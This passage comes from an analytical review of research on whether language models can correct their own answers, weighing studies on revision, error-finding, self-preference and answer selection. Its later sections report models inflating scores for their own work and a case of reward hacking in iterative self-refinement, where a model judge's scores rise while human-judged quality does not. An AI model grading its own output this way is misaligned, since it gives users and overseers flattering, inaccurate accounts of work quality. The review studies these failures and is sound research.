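Kamoi and colleagues' 2024 survey developed these objections into a set of requirements for a fair test of self-correction. One is that the model must start from the best first answer it can give with the available resources. RARR does not meet this requirement because it used search only when revising. A method is allowed to run code only when revising, because there is no program to run before then.

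By this standard, they found more problems with Self-Refine. Some of its initial prompts contained worked examples with the wrong target labels, while its revision prompts described the task correctly. They also objected to experiments on removing harmful content in which the initial prompt didn't ask for a harmless response.

They concluded that no earlier study had shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. This was a finding about the published experiments, so it doesn't prove that such correction is impossible. They did find evidence of success under three conditions:

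- The model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program.
- Developers train the model to criticise or revise. Many of these methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, though later ones such as SCoRe use reinforcement learning.
- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

A question such as "Name some politicians who were born in New York" meets the last condition. A model may list several wrong names, but it can check each one with a separate question. In a method called Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers these separately, and then revises the draft. Few reasoning problems divide so easily into parts that can be checked separately.

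Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring directly how often the feedback is right, because a change in the final score can't show whether the model found its error or got a better answer by chance on the second attempt.

### Twenty-nine open models

The largest recent test produced mixed results. Zhang's September 2026 study, which measured recovery and harm rates separately, had each of 29 open models answer questions and then revise its answers without outside information. The questions came from GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

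| Benchmark | Models tested | Revision lowered accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | +1.7 | −60.9 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | +25.6 | −12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | +27.6 | −41.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest GSM8K gain, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is extremely low for this model, which solved 81.6% of about 100 GSM8K problems with a plain prompt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Other models show the same discrepancy.

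| Model | First answer, Zhang | After revision, Zhang | First answer, Tie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7 | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5 | 36.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9 | 40.9 | 91.1 |

The models most likely started low because they had little or no room to write out their reasoning. Some of Zhang's prompts asked directly for a final answer, and one run described in detail allowed only 256 tokens and left out the chat format such models normally use. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering started much higher, mostly above 70%. The study doesn't give the full settings for the Llama run, so the exact cause is uncertain.

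Whatever the cause, the jump is poor evidence for self-correction. After revision, Llama still solved about half as many problems as it did with one ordinary prompt. Revision corrected 381 of its wrong answers (35.0%) but made 44 of its 230 right answers wrong (19.1%). If those rates held from a starting accuracy of 81.6%, revision would lower accuracy by about 9 points. The rates would probably change with a better first prompt, but the gain depends heavily on the weak start.

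The largest Corr2Cause gain, Qwen3-Coder 30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, may simply have come from answering "no" more often, because the revision prompt told the model to correct any answer the premises didn't justify. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B all began with exactly 84.77%, which is unlikely unless they gave the same answer, presumably "no", to nearly every question. If so, always answering "no" would score higher than Qwen3-Coder did after revision.

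BoolQ is more informative, because most models began with scores between 80% and 90%. Revision usually lowered accuracy there. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 right ones wrong. Devstral 2 lost 60.9 points and fell to 30.5%. Because BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, it must have reversed many correct answers or written responses that the scoring program couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

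Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The most believable gains come from models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. One with 14 billion parameters rose from 79.5% to 86.1% on GSM8K. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from the extra room to reason that a second pass gives the model, whether or not it finds a mistake in the first. In a run of another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first attempts hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before the reasoning was finished.

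### Deciding when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could try to revise only where it will help. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to make this decision using signals from the first response, such as the model's confidence, the length of the answer and whether it was in the right format.

A good gate should beat both keeping every first answer and revising every answer. The gates did this for 19 of 28 models on BoolQ, but only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The best example is Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, which scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the gate added just 0.6 points to the gain from revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, the gate blocked the revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%.

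A gate, like a trained verifier, needs an answer key during training because it learns from cases where revision is known to have helped or hurt. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on examples outside its training data.

### Why checkable constraints are different

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where a second look could plausibly help. Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem lists true-or-false variables and a set of clauses that must all hold. A clause such as "x1 is true or x6 is false" holds if at least one of its parts does.

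One of their examples has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, so finding one that works may take a long search. Checking a proposed solution takes only 40 short steps, and any clause that fails shows where the problem is. A model can therefore find errors in its own solution without knowing the right answer.

The researchers compared five models' first answers with their revised ones, all at temperature zero. BBEH is a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level academic questions. The last column shows results for Gemini 3 Pro on SAT and BBEH, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

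| Benchmark and number of questions | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (234) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answers (about 500) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (400) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
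| HLE, multiple choice (200) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. It changed about 6% of Mistral's right answers to wrong ones, and less than 1% of the other models'. On HLE, which has no comparable check, the share of right answers changed to wrong ones ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5. HLE scores still rose slightly because the models had so few right answers to lose. When a model starts at 10% or 15% on a multiple-choice test, replacing its answers more or less at random may raise the score.

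The SAT result is good evidence that revision is safer when answers are easy to check. The second call may not have been necessary, though. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause, but only the second told the model to go through the clauses one by one. A single prompt with that instruction might have produced some of the gain.

This problem is more serious in the BBEH results. The first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the last one allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new information about the task, but letting a model reason can matter as much as giving it new information. HLE is the fairer comparison because both its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but only two of the five gains there were statistically significant.

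Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also rated the BBEH tasks for ease of checking and the amount of reasoning required. Average gains tended to be larger on tasks that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match) and on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations. But a short-answer prompt would lower accuracy most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, so the correlation with reasoning may partly reflect the prompts. The correlation with ease of checking is harder to explain this way.

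On some tasks, the model has no clear way to tell whether to keep its answer. In the word game Codenames, a player must find one clue that connects three target words without suggesting three others. When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4%, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

### A comparison of correction methods

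Tie and colleagues used their benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. They reached a more favourable conclusion than Huang and colleagues, finding that correction improves accuracy, especially on complex tasks. The table gives averages over nine models for the methods that don't use outside tools. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

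| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 74.9 | 20.0 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 37.4 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

On GSM8K, prompting a model to reason step by step did as well as the best correction methods, so their gains may not come from finding errors. The large gains on GPQA start from suspiciously bad first answers. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but strong models scored below that, including GPT-4o at 22.5%. A method can gain 20 points from such a low start by fixing a fault in the set-up.

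The MATH results are more interesting, because Self-Refine gained 6.7 points and the step-by-step prompt didn't help. However, in one of the Self-Refine runs that Tie and colleagues print as an example, the question asked for the degree of a polynomial, but the model wrote a program that counted cars in a car park and then judged the program correct. They also report no error bars, and with 100 questions a single model's score has a standard error of about 4 points.

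On three of the harder sets, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision improves accuracy as long as the model's initial accuracy is below about 84%. This is probably the study's best evidence that a structured check can do more good than harm.

On 150 MATH problems, Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0%, compared with 68.5% for a direct answer, but it used an average of 2,019 tokens instead of 791. Two or three direct answers would use about as many tokens, but the comparison doesn't include a majority vote.

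### Stronger reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer and often check their work along the way, so asking them to review the finished answer may repeat what they have already done. Tie and colleagues suggest this is why DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a reasoning model, gained so little from self-correction. Its baseline score on MATH was 85.0%, compared with 86.1% using RCI, 84.9% using Self-Refine and 72.7% using Chain-of-Verification.

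Gemini 3 Pro is the strongest model in these experiments. On SAT, it corrected all of its roughly seven wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. On the short-answer BBEH questions, it corrected about 9% of its wrong answers and made 0.5% of its right ones wrong, gaining 1.4 points. The heavy losses that Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-4 and Llama 2 didn't appear, but there was little improvement outside SAT. Google withdrew the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, where the gain of 1.2 points is about two questions.

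These small gains are close to the 1.8 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained unaided on RefineBench. They required two or three model calls per question instead of one, and Stav and colleagues didn't test whether a majority vote using the same number of calls would have produced larger gains.

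## Why does a model miss its own mistakes?

To correct an answer without help, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the faulty step, and repair it. A drop in accuracy after revision doesn't show which of these failed. A model that can't detect errors needs a better judge, while one that can't repair them may not know how to solve the problem.

### Finding the faulty step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except for bracket-matching puzzles, where a program did most of the marking. In one solution, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting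 four words. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle.

Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step, or answer that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own text, reached 24.7% with its best prompt. Asking for more analysis sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. On logical deduction puzzles, GPT-4 scored 67.7% when it gave a plain yes or no for each step and 10.3% when it first reasoned about each step in writing. One likely reason is that every extra check is another chance to mark a correct step as wrong.

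To test whether PaLM 2 could fix an error, the researchers gave it the error's true location. It kept the steps before that point, wrote a different version of the faulty step, and finished the solution from there. As a control, the researchers had it do the same from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Wrong answers repaired: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
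|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing where the mistake was clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But PaLM 2 still left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on every task, so the claim that models "can correct them" is generous. It also changed some right answers to wrong ones when the solution contained a faulty step. At the rates measured for these two effects on the object-tracking task, a model that started at 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

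Evidence is mixed on whether a model finds errors more easily when it can compare its work with a correct solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models failed to locate the first error in students' solutions even when given the reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that a reference often helped a model locate errors, well enough that they could use the resulting feedback to train a verifier.

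### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured how well three models detect and repair their own mistakes. Each model attempted 500 of the more complicated GSM8K problems, and Li then tested it on the ones it got wrong.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
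| Judged wrong by the model | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Repaired in one review | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Repaired with the model's own guess at the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

The strongest model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic slips that they can catch on a second look. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

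This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, and three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, and those classifications are hard to trust when Claude recognised only a tenth of its errors. The pattern isn't universal either, since Gemini 3 Pro repaired all of its few errors on the satisfiability problems that Stav and colleagues used.

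Claude repaired nearly three times as many errors as it recognised, presumably because it solved the problem again and sometimes got a different answer. The gains over three rounds are consistent with this explanation. If each round were an independent attempt with the single-review success rate, three rounds would repair about 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's, close to what Li observed.

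GPT-3.5's high detection rate may also mean little. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### Revising or answering afresh

If models fix errors mainly by solving the problem again, then seeing the first answer should help little. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by comparing five models with a group of non-expert annotators. Both groups answered questions and then revised their answers. In the main reasoning task, they read a mathematics question with a chosen answer, which could be wrong, and picked which of four explanations led to that answer.

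In another version, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct answer. The last column shows how many wrong answers the models then corrected.

| | First answer | After revision | Wrong answers repaired when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.3 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6 | 77.5 | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 81.5 | 37.2% |
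| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 78.7 | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 41.3% |
| People (average) | 83.0 | 88.0 | – |

People gained 5 points from revising their answers, while the models gained almost nothing. Over ten runs, the models did no better when revising than when answering the question again without seeing their first answer. For four models the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Claude did 2 points worse when revising. Newer models behaved similarly, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision.

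The models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that they could detect errors on this task. But a model that simply answered again, without detecting any errors, would produce the same pattern. Suppose it gets a question right nine times in ten. A new attempt will differ from a right first answer only one time in ten, but from a wrong one at least nine times in ten.

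The models were also poor at correcting their mistakes. With four options, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the others would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o only matched that rate, and Mistral and Llama did much worse. This suggests that finding the error is not the whole problem, although the models were told only that they were wrong, not where.

On another task, guessing the 1-to-10 rating that went with a film review, revision made all five models' guesses less accurate. Claude's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while people's fell from 2.43 to 2.00. However, people had more room to improve, and their revised guesses were less accurate than the first guesses of four of the models. The prompt also gave the models the option to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. With a prompt to revise only if they found a specific error, the drop in accuracy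 was smaller but didn't disappear.

Tao and colleagues argue that without outside information, a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading the one it gave. That seems too strong for mathematics or logic, where the question already determines the answer and more computation can find it. The satisfiability results are a counterexample. Tao and colleagues' own data also include a small one. Revision raised Claude's score by 1.8 points on a set of questions about the order of events, a statistically significant gain that they overlook.

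### The same error in someone else's words

Even in the self-revision tests, the prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's, so the models had no obvious reason to defend it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether that attribution matters by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. When the error was that 1 + 1 = 3, a model corrected the user but did not correct the same claim in its own reply.

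The errors ranged from trivial ones like this to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

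These models could correct many of the errors they left alone. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word.

Tsui attributes models' blind spot for their own mistakes to training on polished answers. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning-model output, the median example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training on examples of correction reduced the blind spot.

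Some evidence also comes from the models' internal activity. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui measured how this activity differed between errors made by the user and errors made by the model. When Tsui shifted the activity toward the user-error pattern, the models corrected more of their own errors, even though the text was the same.

But the experiment exaggerates how much this matters in practice. A user who offers a wrong answer is implicitly asking for a response, while a model that has just finished an answer would normally stop. More importantly, the experiment used planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, but they still missed at least 89% whether the errors appeared as their own or as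 the user's.

The blind spot therefore helps explain why models rarely correct themselves in the middle of an answer. It explains failures in loops such as Self-Refine much less well, because those loops already present the draft in a new prompt and ask for criticism.

### Judging an answer without explaining what is wrong

A model may also detect that an answer is bad but be unable to describe the problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) looked for this gap in OpenAI models trained to summarise passages, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks, so in principle it could use any knowledge behind its judgments in its critiques.

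They put the three abilities on a common scale by measuring how good the resulting answers were:

- For generation, they took the average quality of one answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers, scored how likely each was to contain a flaw, and kept the better one.
- For critique, the model wrote two answers and a criticism of each, and people judged how valid and severe the criticisms were. The answer with the less serious criticism won.

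If discrimination picks better answers than critique does, the model is using information it hasn't put into words. Discrimination did better on summaries and satisfiability problems, and the gap for summaries didn't shrink in larger models. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap between a model's scoring and its critiques does not necessarily mean that the model knows of specific flaws it fails to mention. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without knowing what was wrong with it. The comparison also favours critique in one respect, because people filtered out the invalid criticisms. In refinement loops, a written critique can therefore carry less information than a simple score. In their tests, critiques helped large models improve summaries only when the model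 chose the best of several critiques. Rewriting eight times without any critique and keeping the best version may have worked better.

A model can still give useful written feedback when it doesn't have to decide whether a solution is wrong. On hard mathematics problems, Wu and Raghunathan replaced a verifier's verdicts with correct ones. Adding the untrained Qwen3-8B's own feedback then raised the share of problems solved by 5.2 percentage points over a bare message that the solution seemed incorrect.

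Explaining a mistake after seeing the right answer is a different ability from finding it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders, then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation. In 68 of 114 explanations, DeepSeek V4 said it had relied on stereotypes. Yet without hints about the source of the texts, it was right only 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence averaged 88%. With only three texts, this is just a case study, but it gives good reason not to treat a model's fluent admission of error as evidence that it could have found the error itself.

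### Preference for its own text

A model that favours its own writing will also miss faults in it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by people. The researchers asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. Because models often favour an option for its position, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

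All three models favoured their own summaries. If two models each prefer their own summary to the other's, at least one must be wrong, so the researchers can detect bias between models without human ratings. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

Panickssery and colleagues used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Swapping the labels gave mixed evidence that recognition causes the preference. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when the label was false. On the other set, and for Llama 2, the labels made no clear difference. The researchers accept that the correlation doesn't show what causes the preference.

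A good model should often prefer its own answer, because that answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where the model's answer is better from cases where it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models gave a wrong answer, they were more biased towards it than weaker models were towards their own wrong answers. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful bias.

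The reply successfully defends models as general judges, but it does little to support self-correction. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, only the first model will be right on about 36, and only the second on about 6. If the first model always prefers its own answer, it will be right to do so in 36 of those 42 cases, but it will also reject all 6 answers that could have corrected it.

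### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

These errors of judgment can build up in a refinement loop. Xu and colleagues measured self-bias, the model's score for its own translation minus a human's score, over ten rounds of refining translations from Yoruba to English. Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. These figures come from one graduate student's ratings of 50 examples, but an automatic measure of quality showed the same pattern.

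GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. Its first version had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the meaning, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. After two rewrites the error remained, and the main changes were to words like "currently" and "elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

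GPT-4 was able to fix this sentence when a separate program with access to a correct translation marked the location, type and severity of each error. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. As with PaLM 2's puzzles, repair was much easier when the model was given the errors' locations.

Scores can also rise without favouritism. If a judge's scores contain random error, the highest of many scores tends to belong to an answer the judge has overrated. Xu and colleagues found this pattern when Llama 2 7B chose among its own translations, with its bias rising from 8.8 points for one candidate to 20.9 for the best of 32. Their refinement loop selected in a similar way, because it accepted a rewrite only if the model gave it a higher score.

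Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found another cause in the conversation itself. A model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, using scores and advice from a second copy of itself. People graded the essays with the same instructions, but saw only one version of each. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept improving only for grammar and punctuation.

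When GPT-3.5 saw a single essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between its scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history. A simple preference for its own style can't explain this, because the text and the model were the same. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and judge to misread the grading criteria in the same way. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

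In 2026, Wu and Raghunathan also found that an untrained verifier's scores rose over as many as 20 rounds while accuracy stayed flat, on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. On similarly hard science questions, checking and revising raised accuracy from 1.5% to 2.1% in the harder of two groups and lowered it from 11.5% to 11.4% in the other. A verifier trained to find errors was better calibrated. When both verifiers accepted the same share of answers, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct.

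## Can a model pick the best of its own answers?

A model that can't find the mistake in an answer might still recognise that another of its answers is better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo. Each model answered a question several times at temperature 0.7, then had to pick the best answer from a single prompt containing all of them.

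The researchers compared the average score of the answers the model picked with the average score of answers drawn at random from the same candidates, subtracting the second from the first. A random candidate is what a user would get by asking once, so a positive difference means that choosing helped. If the model's reply didn't name a candidate, which was rare, they gave it the worst candidate's score.

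The four tasks were GSM8K, general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers out of 10. Each cell in the table gives the score of a random candidate, then the score of the model's pick.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 | 3.34 → 3.25 |
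| Llama 2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 | 4.87 → 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 | 6.65 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.2 → 92.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 56.2 → 55.1 | 8.60 → 8.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 | 8.44 → 8.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 | – |
| Average change, all models | −0.76 | −0.99 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

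Jiang and colleagues reported no statistically significant advantage from having a model choose among its own answers in 54 of 56 tests. They actually ran 55 tests, because they left out GPT-4 Turbo on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the grader. The two exceptions were Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Scoring each candidate separately gave similar results, and giving the Llama 2 chat models more worked examples didn't consistently help.

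### Bad judges and similar candidates

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models aren't reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing them. Results from some of the weaker models clearly support this. On GSM8K, the answers Llama 2 70B Chat picked scored 5.9 points lower than random picks. However, the average loss on TriviaQA comes entirely from Llama 2 7B, which lost 16.9 points. The other 13 models gained an average of 0.2 points.

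For the stronger models, a small gain could mean that the model is a bad judge or that few questions have both right and wrong candidates. Suppose a model's candidates are all right on 90% of questions, all wrong on 6%, and half right on the remaining 4%. A random candidate scores 92%, and a perfect judge scores 94%, which is pass@N. A judge that finds a right answer in three-quarters of the mixed cases gains only 1 point, but that is half of the possible 2. Randomly chosen candidates from GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% on GSM8K, so even a perfect judge could have gained at most 6.4 points, and probably fewer. Dividing the gain by the difference between pass@N and the random score would be a fairer measure.

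The wrong candidates may also have been unusually hard to reject, because they were answers the same model was likely to produce. Jiang and colleagues tested this by making the wrong candidates easier to spot. On TriviaQA, they replaced these candidates with correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. Selection then improved on both datasets, by a large margin on TriviaQA.

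Some of the significance tests also look wrong. Llama 2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, with a reported p-value of 0.07. On the full set of 17,944 questions, that is a net gain of about 250 questions, which would have been significant even if choosing had changed the result on every question. The researchers may have tested a smaller sample. Either way, some of the "non-significant" gains may be real, though small.

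The models are also old, and none had learned to reason at length before answering. The strongest four had positive differences on nearly every task, and the differences tended to grow with a model's ability. Jiang and colleagues suspected that next-token pretraining might cause the weakness, because two models pretrained differently gained 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But those two models were also trained on different data, and newer next-token models have since gained much more from choosing among their own answers.

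### Choosing and checking are different tasks

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that picking the right answer from a list is easier than deciding whether a single answer is right. A model that can verify answers perfectly can also pick the right one from a list, by checking each option and returning the one that passes. The reverse doesn't always hold, because picking relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct.

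Their experiments with the Qwen models are consistent with this. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and on the hardest MATH problems, models scored much higher when they saw all the options together than when they judged each option separately. When judging options separately, they were about as accurate as when answering without options.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. To pass a question in the separate test, a model had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of four-option questions. Benchmark options can also contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, and it picked the right option 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

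A model's answers may all be wrong, but then every choice is equally bad, so the model can choose among them without knowing that one is right. This makes picking the better answer easier than judging whether each one is correct, provided that the answers differ in a way the model can detect.

### One at a time, in pairs or in groups

Pointwise judging takes one call per candidate, but the scores often tie. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the model judged the solutions one at a time, it gave 12 of them a score of 10 out of 10, and the procedure returned a program that was too slow to pass the tests.

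Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce ties in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a score of 8 a probability of 60% and a score of 9 a probability of 40%, the candidate gets 8.4. With ordinary whole-number scoring, 27% of their comparisons between attempts at computer tasks had ended in ties. However, they mostly used one model to judge another's work.

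Pairwise judging lets the model focus on where two candidates differ, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 120 for 16 candidates to 8,128 for 128, so practical methods must choose which pairs to compare. The order of presentation can also influence the verdict. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) found that GPT-5 mini preferred the first solution shown only 32% to 36% of the time when comparing GPT-5.2's solutions. Judging each pair in both orders reveals verdicts that depend on the order, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

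Groupwise judging needs fewer calls, although each prompt is longer and the model has more to keep track of.

### V1-Infer: a tournament between close rivals

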